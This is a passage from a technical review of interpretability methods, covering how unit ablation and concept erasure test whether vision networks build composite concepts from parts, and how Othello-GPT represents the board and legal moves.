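Bau and colleagues conclude that object detectors break scene recognition into simpler sub-problems. They have good evidence that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each scene. Their evidence that these units matter because they detect snow or mountains is weaker, since the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards.

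One problem is that the 1,825 concepts don't include scenes. A unit that responded to ski resorts as a whole would still get the label of the closest object, probably "snow". Removing that unit would then damage the composite directly.

Removing the snow unit also doesn't remove all information about snow from the layer. Several units can match the same concept, and others may carry weaker information about it. In the same paper's experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches, the researchers did choose units by their labels. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%, so almost half remained.

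A unit labelled as an object detector may not detect that object reliably. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a unit in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 pictures of monarchs, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all. They also examined the units that network dissection had matched best to buses in three networks, including a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Buses activated these units more than other objects did on average, but none of the units met a common standard for object detectors, that at least 75% of a unit's top pictures belong to one class.

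Zero is a normal output for a unit that finds nothing, so setting these units to zero is also closer to signalling that there is no snow than to removing information about snow. (*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in a different image classifier.) The experiment therefore shows that the network needs these units to be active before it classifies a scene as "ski resort", but it does not show how well the network would do with no information about snow.

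Bau and colleagues also changed the pixels of a ski-resort photograph, too slightly for people to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those most important to the original scene and the false one. This fits their account, but an attack that changes the classification will change whatever units it depends on, whether or not they detect objects.

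### Selective units that seem not to matter

Morcos and colleagues had earlier questioned whether units that respond to one class are important at all. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average output for the class that activates it most and m₂ is its average for all other classes. They then removed units one at a time and measured the network's loss over all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a classifier for ten kinds of object, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, though they noted that they had tested selectivity only for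 classes, not for features such as "snow".

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) resolved much of this conflict in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which by itself lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points. In a version trained to recognise objects, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part.

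For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some classes will lose a few points by chance, but removing random directions from the same layer did less damage to individual classes. Removing the five units whose loss most hurt a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, whereas removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

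Zhou and colleagues also came close to testing whether a unit's meaning predicts the damage from removing it. They trained a simple classifier to predict which scene a unit's removal would harm most, using only the unit's overlap with about 1,200 visual concepts. On units from two networks it had not seen, it was right 38.7% of the time, far above chance for 365 scenes. A unit's meaning therefore partly predicts its role. But the concepts included scenes as well as objects, so some of the success may come from units that already represented the scene.

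The results also depend on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues randomly disabled half of the layer's units at each training step, removing any one unit afterwards reduced accuracy on individual classes much less, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. If removing a single unit has no effect, the reason may therefore be only that training has spread the feature over many units.

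Units that are selective for a class don't all matter equally to recognising it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. Linear probes could identify the class well both from units that responded strongly to it and from units that responded much more to other classes, but removing the latter units had no effect on recognising the class. Removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage.

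A likely reason is that units that respond to other classes are already almost inactive when the class is present, so setting them to zero changes little. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on pictures of the class itself. If these units normally keep the network from classifying other pictures as a junco (a small bird), removing them would cause errors on those pictures, which this measure does not capture.

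Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested the separate question of whether a network needs to develop selective units at all. They penalised selectivity during training and found that networks didn't need it to do well.

### Choosing units by meaning first

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, chose units to remove by what they responded to, rather than by how much damage removing them caused. They used an AlexNet that had learned to tell photographs apart without category labels. With a separate set of test images, they identified the units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then trained a linear readout to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories from the network's final features, froze it, and set one group of units to zero throughout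 the network.

Each removal harmed different categories. Without the face units, the network lost the most accuracy on several dog breeds and on objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. For the ten worst-affected categories, the share of images with the correct label among the network's top five guesses fell by 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers picked these categories using one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy on another. Removing equal numbers of random units from each layer didn't produce meaningful differences between categories.

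A face is not part of what makes something a seat belt, so the seat-belt result only resembles a composite depending on a constituent. The face is more of a contextual cue, like the snow that led a classifier to mistake a husky for a wolf. Prince and colleagues also removed face units from the first five layers only, and face units in the sixth then responded much less to faces. The later face units therefore depend on the earlier ones, but both represent the same category, so this doesn't test whether the network builds one concept from another. The study also didn't check whether faces could still be decoded after the removal.

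### Tests on current vision models

These experiments mostly used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Matching a unit to an object by location is less reliable in vision transformers. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patches where a feature is active are often not the ones that cause it to be active. For example, a feature that seemed to detect open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose.

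Han and colleagues studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers now often remove these features instead of neurons. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP transformer. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%. Removing the features most often active for a class then severely reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number was large. But these features were chosen by class, one layer before the end, so they can easily include features that represent the class itself. For example,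 one feature in the study responds to hens, an ImageNet class.

In VGG-16, keeping only 20 units was nearly enough to recognise a ski resort, but important features are not always sufficient on their own. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes groups of connected features for abstract concepts. Keeping only one of these groups worked no better than keeping a random group of the same size. Restoring the most active 3 to 4% of the other features brought back almost the full effect, but only if the original group was also kept.

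The clearest recent result from removing units comes from AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They retrained a model that handles images, sound and text so that units with similar responses would lie close together on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. Suppressing the 10% of units in its image encoder that were most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero but largely spared identification of bodies, scenes and objects. Activating 15% of the face units made the model identify a face in nearly every picture. Like Prince and colleagues, they chose units by the concept those units respond to, but they then measured the model's performance on that same concept.

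*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) comes closer to testing composite concepts. It erases named concepts from a vision model's final embedding, using LEACE or one of two other methods, and passes the result to the part of the model that produces the answer. But the model may already have computed the composite by that stage.

### A test that starts from "snow"

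To find out whether a network uses snow to recognise ski resorts, an experimenter would have to choose the feature by its meaning and remove it before "ski resort" appears:

1. Use a segmentation network to measure how much of each photograph shows snow, and confirm a sample by hand.
2. Probe every layer for snow and for ski resorts, and pick a layer where only snow is readable.
3. Erase snow at every position. LEACE also works for quantities, such as the share of a picture that snow covers. The formula is the one for a yes/no feature, with the difference between the class averages replaced by each entry's covariance with the quantity.
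4. Train new snow probes at that layer and the later ones, and check that mountains, houses and trees are still readable.
5. Test the network on ski resorts and on snowless scenes with mountains, houses and trees, such as alpine villages in summer. Chairlifts and skiers would still give some resorts away, so the floor is above 50%.

If the network uses snow to classify scenes, erasing it should lower accuracy on ski resorts and other snowy scenes, but not on bedrooms. Comparing this with setting only the snow unit to zero would also be useful. If erasing snow lowers accuracy much more, the network also uses information about snow from other units. If it lowers accuracy much less, even though new probes can no longer find snow, the unit probably carried something else that mattered, perhaps part of "ski resort" itself.

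## Invented categories built from shape, layout and stroke

Nobody can say exactly which features make a photograph a ski resort, so it is hard to predict how removing one of them should affect a network. Lovering and Pavlick therefore invented categories with exact definitions. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines. They removed one defining feature at a time from the activations of five image networks, and classifiers could still name the categories far more accurately than they should have without that feature. The experiment found no evidence that the composite concepts depend on their constituent features, but its design leaves several other explanations open.

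### Fodor's conditions

The tests are based on Jerry Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, which sets out five conditions for any theory of concepts. As Keil and Wilson (2000) list them in *The Concept Concept*, a review of the book, concepts must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, combine with each other, in many cases be learned, and be shared between people. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and turned the other conditions into four tests.

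The two conditions that matter most here are that concepts must be built from other concepts, as "gray car" is built from "gray" and "car", and that they must have effects. If a network's concept of a dax is built partly from "oval", removing "oval" should change what the network does with a dax.

Lovering and Pavlick use Fodor's theory as a specification, without claiming that it is right. They simplify it by studying only conjunctions, where the order of the parts makes no difference. Their tests therefore don't cover cases like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which have the same parts but different meanings.

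### Eighteen categories and five networks

Each image shows a group of shapes with one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations has its own name and 1,000 training images. For example, a "dax" has ovals, and a "blick" differs from it only in having rectangles. A "surp" and a "slup" differ from a dax only in layout.

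The categories are hard for people, who did much worse than the networks. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each category and asked them to name the category of new images. The majority answer was correct 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, and people often confused clean with fuzzy outlines.

Three of the five networks were pretrained, and Lovering and Pavlick left their weights unchanged. One was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the other two were a convolutional network and a vision transformer from CLIP. The remaining two of the five were convolutional networks trained from random weights on the invented categories. Each network encoded an image as a single activation. Linear probes read the three constituents from this activation, and a linear classifier chose one of the 18 names.

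### The four tests

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The classifier's answer follows the defining features of the image | About 98% correct |
| Same type | A probe for a constituent works on combinations absent from its training data | Passed, with better results after more varied training |
| Modular | After an edit removes a constituent, its probe is at or below chance and probes for the others stay above 75% | Largely passed |
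| Causal | After the same edit, the chosen name is right about the removed constituent only at chance, and right about the others over 75% of the time | All five encoders failed |

Chance is 33% for layout and shape, and 50% for stroke. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the 75% threshold is arbitrary.

A harder version of the first test gave each category its own colour in most or all of the training images. When colour matched category in 99% of them, classifiers on the pretrained encoders still labelled about 75% of the test images correctly, where colour no longer helped. Even when colour always matched category in training, these classifiers used shape rather than colour about half the time. The encoders trained from scratch relied more on colour.

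The important difference is between the last two tests. Suppose the edit removes layout, meaning all three layouts at once. A classifier should still tell a dax from a blick, because they differ in shape. But it should have to guess between "dax", "surp" and "slup", which differ only in layout, and so get the layout right a third of the time. The layout probe fell to about chance, and the probes for shape and stroke mostly kept working. Yet the classifier's names were still right about layout far more often than a third of the time. The same happened when the edit removed shape or stroke, both for categories the edit had been fitted on and for those it hadn't.

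### Two ways to store a dax

Lovering and Pavlick infer that the classifier relies on a different part of the activation than the probes do. They suggest that the encoder may represent the composite, "dax", as a separate symbol alongside its constituents, and that the classifier uses only the composite. Alternatively, they suggest that the edit may have failed to remove the constituent, perhaps because INLP finds only linear encodings.

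The first explanation bears on a dispute about what counts as a constituent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin held that an expression's classical constituents must be present whenever the expression is. By that standard, if an activation still represents "dax" after losing "oval", then "oval" was not a constituent of "dax". Other philosophers, including David Chalmers, accept a looser kind of structure, in which the parts can be computed from the whole without being pieces of it. A successful probe shows that a part can be computed from the whole, but not that the network uses it.

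Much depends on how an activation stores the categories, as a small calculation shows. In one possible encoder, the activation has eight entries, one for each value of layout, shape and stroke. A linear classifier can name every category by adding the relevant entries. "Dax" scores 3 for a dax, and every other name scores 2 or less. In a second encoder, the activation has 18 entries, one for each category, and the classifier picks the largest.

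We can use LEACE to erase layout completely from both encoders. In the first, all three layout entries become 1/3, so "dax", "surp" and "slup" tie. In the second, when the image shows a dax, the "dax" entry falls from 1 to 0.89, the entries for the other five horizontal categories fall from 0 to −0.11, and the remaining 12 rise from 0 to 0.06. The average activation is now the same for every layout, so linear probes can't recover layout, but the "dax" entry is still the largest.

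| What the activation stores | Layout probe after complete linear erasure | Names with the right layout |
|---|---|---|
| Eight constituents | Chance | 33% |
| Eighteen composites | Chance | 100% |

In the second row, the modular and causal tests disagree again, even though the erasure was perfect by the usual linear standard. Layout information remains in the differences between individual categories, which a classifier with 18 options can use but a layout probe can't.

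Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove a more general version of this result in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. After linear erasure, no single score from a linear output layer can reveal the erased property, but choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step and can still reveal it. Earlier work, including the amnesic probing experiments, had assumed that a linear output layer couldn't recover the property. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then trained a classifier to sort the biographies into whatever groups would best reveal gender. Between four and eight groups were enough to recover it almost perfectly. A classifier trained for an ordinary purpose may reveal much less, but the 18 invented names are unusually revealing because each one specifies the layout exactly.

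### Following the concepts through the layers

Lovering and Pavlick also considered that the encoder might detect constituents in early layers and combine them later, so that by the final layer the classifier needs only the composite. Editing the final activation would not reveal this serial wiring, described earlier, because the constituents would already have been combined.

To test whether errors about the constituents cause errors about the composite, they trained probes for the three constituents at every layer and combined the outputs into a category name. If the outputs are "horizontal", "rectangle" and "clean", the composed answer is "blick". They compared the accuracy of the composed answers with that of a classifier trained to name the category directly from the same layer. If constituent errors do cause composite errors, the two accuracies should be about equal. For example, if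 the probes are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the composed answer should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50% of the time.

The overall accuracies fitted this prediction fairly well. The composites became readable only after their constituents, and direct classification was usually close to the composed probes or slightly better, especially in the networks trained from scratch. However, this is only weak evidence that the network combines the features, because a linear classifier can combine the constituents itself as soon as they are readable, as the eight-entry encoder shows.

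The probes and the direct classifier agreed less well on individual images. If the probes mistake a dax for a blick, the classifier should make the same mistake. Lovering and Pavlick measured this agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It stayed fairly low until the final layer, except perhaps in the CLIP transformer. The probes and the classifier therefore made similar numbers of mistakes, but on different images.

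Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, because if a layer doesn't distinguish ovals from rectangles, both methods have to guess, and independent guesses often differ. The high agreement at the final layer is just as hard to interpret. If the methods are each right 98% of the time, they must agree on at least 96% of images, whether or not one depends on the other. Comparing only the images that the probes get wrong, at layers where the constituents are readable but not perfectly, would be more informative.

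They averaged each layer's activations over the channels and kept the spatial positions, which may also have hidden some features. In a convolutional network, a channel is the output of one filter, such as the snow detector in the scene classifier, so averaging mixes the detectors together and leaves only a map of how active the layer is at each position. This map should preserve layout better than shape or stroke.

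### How strong is the negative result?

The edit was very limited, because in the reported runs Lovering and Pavlick used only the first round of INLP, which they describe as removing the most salient direction. The average activations for the three layouts normally form a triangle, and deleting one direction can't move all three corners to the same point. A new classifier could therefore still identify the layout correctly at least two thirds of the time if there were no noise. This argument doesn't apply if the first round in fact deleted one direction per layout, as INLP can. It also can't explain why stroke survived the edit, because stroke has only two values. One possible explanation for that is the extra copies that new probes found in Jiang's networks.

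More rounds of INLP didn't help, because they damaged all the constituents, not only the intended one. INLP therefore can't remove a constituent cleanly here, but methods such as RLACE, which needed far fewer directions to hide gender in BERT, still might.

The drop in performance of the constituent's own probe is weak evidence that INLP removed the constituent. The linear probe in the modular test and the one that guided INLP target the same property, so they probably rely on nearly the same direction. Lovering and Pavlick also appear to have kept the test probe frozen, so its failure doesn't show that a refitted probe would fail too.

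One result suggests that some layout information remained in the CLIP transformer after layout was removed. In the version with more varied training data, the layout probe scored far below 33%. If its answers were unrelated to layout, it would be right a third of the time on a balanced set of images. To score much lower, it has to make systematic mistakes that depend on the layout. The modular test counts this result as a pass because it accepts any score at or below chance.

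The three pretrained encoders had never been trained on the names "dax" or "blick", and their weights stayed fixed. A linear probe added afterwards produced these names, so the composite here is the probe's output. The causal test therefore compares two sets of probes on the same activation. It shows that the two sets don't rely on exactly the same directions, but it doesn't test whether the encoder computes one concept from another.

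This objection is weaker for the encoders trained from scratch, because they did learn the categories. But the task didn't require them to form composites either, since a linear classifier can name all 18 categories from separate constituents. If they did form composites, they did so before the edit, and at that point even completely removing the constituent might have no effect.

A positive result would have been ambiguous for the same reasons. A fall in the layout accuracy of the names to 33% would have shown that the final classifier used the erased encoding of layout, but not that any earlier layer had built "dax" from it.

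### What a repeat would need

A better version of the experiment could keep the images but would need to change the task, the edit and the checks.

1. Train the whole network on categories that it can't name by adding up separate features. One category could contain horizontal ovals and vertical rectangles, and another could contain vertical ovals and horizontal rectangles. This is the XOR design from earlier, so the floor is 50%.
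2. Find a layer where layout and shape are readable but the category is not. Edit every position, because layout is a property of the whole arrangement.
3. Erase layout with LEACE. Then train new layout probes at that layer and the following ones, including a separate probe for each combination of shape and stroke. These would detect the kind of information that survived in the 18-entry encoder.
4. Check that shape and stroke are still readable, and compare the effect with that of random deletions of equal variance.
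5. In a separate run, change "horizontal" to "vertical" instead of erasing it. The network should switch to the other category.

Lepori, Pavlick and colleagues ran the published experiment closest to this one. They edited early layers of networks trained to judge whether two objects are the same or different. They placed every object exactly within the boundaries of one patch or four, so they knew which positions to edit. However, their composites are relations between two objects instead of conjunctions of features, and they changed features without erasing them.

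*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a Brown University project that extends Lovering's work, uses the original images. It tests only the CLIP transformer, again with frozen weights, and adds classifiers of varying depth that predict the categories with over 95% accuracy. As before, deleting one direction with INLP lowered the probe's accuracy but left the predicted categories largely correct, while deleting more directions damaged everything.

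RLACE gave a different result. When it removed several directions, accuracy on the category names fell along with the probe's accuracy, while the other constituents largely survived. This would be expected from the eight-entry encoder but not from the 18-entry one. It suggests that CLIP's final activation stores layout, shape and stroke separately, and that the original edit failed because it was incomplete. Separate storage would make sense for a network that had never learned the category names.

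But the RLACE result depended heavily on the settings. The project tried removing 1, 5, 10 and 15 directions, with 1,000 to 75,000 training steps. Removing one direction was too little, and removing 15 damaged other concepts. The default of 75,000 steps often worked less well than 10,000. Choosing the settings that lower accuracy most can exaggerate the effect, and the project reports no matched random deletions for comparison.

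The project attributes INLP's failure to the network being able to reconstruct the concept through other pathways. That can't be the reason when only a linear classifier follows the edit, because no later layers could reconstruct the concept. The classifier must have been using information that was still in the activation.

The project also edited the transformer's inner layers with the gradient method from Tucker and colleagues to change a constituent's value. The category names often changed to match, most easily for layout and least easily for stroke. The edits worked better in later layers and when the probe guiding them was attached to the final layer. But an edit guided by a final-layer probe can make any change that eventually alters the probe's output, even if the edited layer doesn't normally encode the constituent that way.

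The project is not the kind of repeat described above, because it covers only one of the five encoders, still erases features after the encoder has finished, and still gets the composite from a classifier added to a frozen network. It makes incomplete erasure a more likely explanation of the original result for CLIP, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on these categories would build them from their parts.

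## Board squares and legal moves in Othello models

In Othello, the composite concept is part of the task the network learns, whereas in the experiments with invented categories, the category names mostly came from classifiers added to frozen networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of the squares played so far, and its task is to predict the next one. The input doesn't include the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that there is a board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, so the model can't just have memorised games.

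In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. "A4 is a legal move" is therefore a composite concept, and the states of the other squares are its constituents. Suppose it is black's turn and only row 4 can make A4 legal.

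| A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | Can black play A4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | white | white | black | empty | Yes |
| empty | white | white | white | empty | No |
| empty | black | white | black | empty | No |
| empty | white | black | black | empty | Yes |

Changing D4 or B4 makes the move illegal, but changing C4 doesn't, because black still traps the disc on B4. Each line works like an AND, and the lines combine like an OR because one line is enough to make a move legal.

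The input doesn't give the constituents either. A disc can change colour many times after it is played, so the network has to compute the disc's current colour from the whole list of moves.

### Reading the board

When Li and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square black, white or empty, the probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes made of small neural networks reduced the error to 1.7%, which suggested a nonlinear encoding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes were 99% accurate from the fifth layer on if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Whether a disc is black is an XOR of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the model encodes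 the board linearly.

Probe accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline here too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how accurately each square's state can be predicted from who played there and when, ignoring later changes of colour. The linear black/white probe was about 74% accurate, which is below this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks those changes.

### Editing the board

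To test whether the model uses the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change one square and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They made the edits by following the gradient of their nonlinear probe, the method described earlier. Starting after the fourth layer, they edited the activation at the latest move, ran the next layer, edited the result, and repeated this through the last layer. Half of their 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game can reach.

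Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, h′ = h + αw, where w is the linear probe's direction for the new state and α sets the strength. They also found a direction for "this disc has just changed colour" and subtracted it to undo the change.

| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
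| Linear, change the colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Linear, set the square to empty | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Linear, undo a colour change | 0.49 | 1.69 |

If the altered board has N legal moves, the researchers compare them with the model's top N moves. Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors means that at most 6% of cases contained a mistake. The success on unreachable boards is especially informative because the model can't have learned the legal moves for those boards from examples.

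The linear results are unlikely to come from edits in the last few layers acting directly on the output scores. The direction for "D4 is yours" is the same in every position, so its direct effect on each move's score would be roughly the same every time. But which moves become legal depends on the other squares, so later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board.

Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time to see which ones a predicted move depended on. In most cases, these were the squares that made the move legal. If the move trapped several discs in a line, only the nearest one mattered, as in the table for A4. If it trapped discs along two lines, changing one line didn't remove the prediction, which is the OR case described earlier.

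Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, repeated the linear edits and got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edited square in each test position, which probably makes the edits look more reliable than a single fixed strength would. They also found that "D4 is mine" is itself composed of a code for the square and a code for its state. A probe that combines one code for each square with one code for each state was as accurate as 64 separate probes, with little more than half as many parameters.

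### Why one layer is not enough

The successful edits change activations only at the position of the latest move, but at several layers. In the earlier write-up *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda edited only the activation after the fifth layer. This worked in individual cases, but it needed tuning and was imperfect.

An edit at one layer may not last, partly because the activations at earlier moves are left unedited. They still carry information about the old board, and attention heads in the next layer can copy it to the latest position. In one example from Li and colleagues, a probe detected the new colour of C4 right after the edit, but the original colour one layer later. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the change lasted.

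Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain this by dividing the network in two at a layer. The second half's only input is that layer's activations at all positions, so an edit at one position leaves unedited information at the others. Repeating the edit at several layers compensates for this. They suggest that editing every position at a single layer might also work well, but say that nobody has developed such an edit. It would be complicated because it would have to alternate from one move to the next, since a white disc is "yours" on black's turn and "mine" on white's.

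The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it starts. Li and colleagues found that edits in the first layers work less well because the board is not yet reliably encoded there. Edits to only the last layers change what the probe detects, but leave the model too little computation to work out the new legal moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) similarly report that their Othello models use the encoded board only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

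### Moves that come before the board

If the model computes legal moves from the board state, the board state should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this at every stage of the game. They found the earliest layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer where the model's top N moves were all legal. They got predictions from middle layers by applying the model's final output step to those layers' activations.

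In the first half of the game, the complete board was usually correct from an earlier layer than the legal moves, though for the first few moves both were sometimes correct from the same layer. From about move 30 of 60, the legal moves were sometimes correct first, and this became more common towards the end. Because requiring every square to be correct is strict, the researchers repeated the count requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares that make each legal move playable. The legal moves were still sometimes correct first.

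In those cases, the model can't have derived its early prediction from a complete and correct board of the kind the probes detect. It may have guessed from the empty squares instead, since late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. If six squares are empty and five are legal, choosing five of the six at random gives exactly the right set one time in six. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, so the model already encodes which squares are empty by that point. Alternatively, the probes may have misread the board. They also become less accurate late in the game, and the model may encode some squares in a form they miss.

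The model still uses the board late in the game. In 1,000 positions after move 30, linear edits to the board representation reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later ones refine it using the board. Either would mean that the late-game wiring is mixed. Earlier in the game, the model computes the board before the legal moves, which fits a serial wiring but doesn't rule out a second route.

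Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it fully determines the network's output, and allow for weaker cases where it determines only some aspect of the output. Successful edits don't establish completeness, because the output could also depend on other information in the activations. A further test is to compare the network's predictions after different sequences of moves that lead to the same board with the same player to move. If the board determines the output, the predictions should match. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that in earlier research, a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test, unlike the version trained on random games. Even the version trained on random games is less reliable late in the game, and the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

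### Setting a square to "empty" does not erase it

Nanda and colleagues describe setting a square to "empty" as erasing it, but this is a counterfactual edit that encodes the square as having no disc. Erasure in the sense of LEACE would remove the information that later layers could use to distinguish mine, yours and empty. No published study appears to have tried this on Othello-GPT's board, so the evidence shows that legal-move predictions change when the encoded board is edited, but not how well the model would predict legal moves without that encoding.

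Erasure could help to distinguish serial from mixed wiring. An experimenter could erase D4 and test only positions where the legality of A4 depends on it, half of them legal and half illegal. A model with no information about D4 would be right 50% of the time. If accuracy fell to 50% in the middle of the game but fell less near the end, that would support a shortcut late in the game. The erasure would have to cover every position in the move sequence, for the same reason that single-layer edits let information through. It would also have to continue through the layers that compute the board, because the model could reconstruct D4 from the list of moves.

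Erasing the whole board would be a much cruder test, because deleting the same number of random dimensions might also do serious damage. It would remove up to 124 of the activation's 512 dimensions, two for each of the 60 squares with three possible states and one for each of the four central squares, which are never empty.

### One board for several games

If "D4 is mine" is a constituent, the model should be able to use it in more than one composite. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training transformers on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. Another removes trapped discs from the board and lets a player move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

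Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the model's encoding of the board in either variant almost as well as probes trained on the variant itself. In the second variant, the model therefore uses the same encoding of a square with a different rule for legal moves. A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98 (compared with 0.68 for random directions). These results come from one trained model per pair of games. The board edits covered all eight layers, so they don't show which layers matter.

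Some sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and the first variant but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the model's handling of these sequences to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. Setting the circuit's outputs to zero lowered the total probability of valid moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves valid only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. A researcher who measured only the total probability of valid moves could easily have concluded that the circuit was unimportant.

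### Many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model computes the board and the legal moves by applying many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule also fires by mistake when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the model then gets the colours right only in later layers. The researchers can't rule out that the model also uses a single general algorithm, but the model can't simply replay the game, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

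The model also seems to use local rules to compute legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each respond almost exclusively to patterns for one move. Nanda had found a neuron whose input weights match the probe directions for an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own, in a diagonal line. This fits a model that first encodes the board and then computes legal moves from it, with each neuron combining a few squares. The local rules may therefore be how the model builds and uses a board representation, rather than an alternative to one.

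Removing these neurons tests an intermediate composite concept, "this line makes the move legal". When Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time from the middle layers, the probability of the relevant move fell by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed neurons in groups. They first fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's output from the board, which worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it a legal move and set the neurons for one pattern to zero. They compared positions containing only this pattern with positions containing only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the centre.

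| Effect on the move | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
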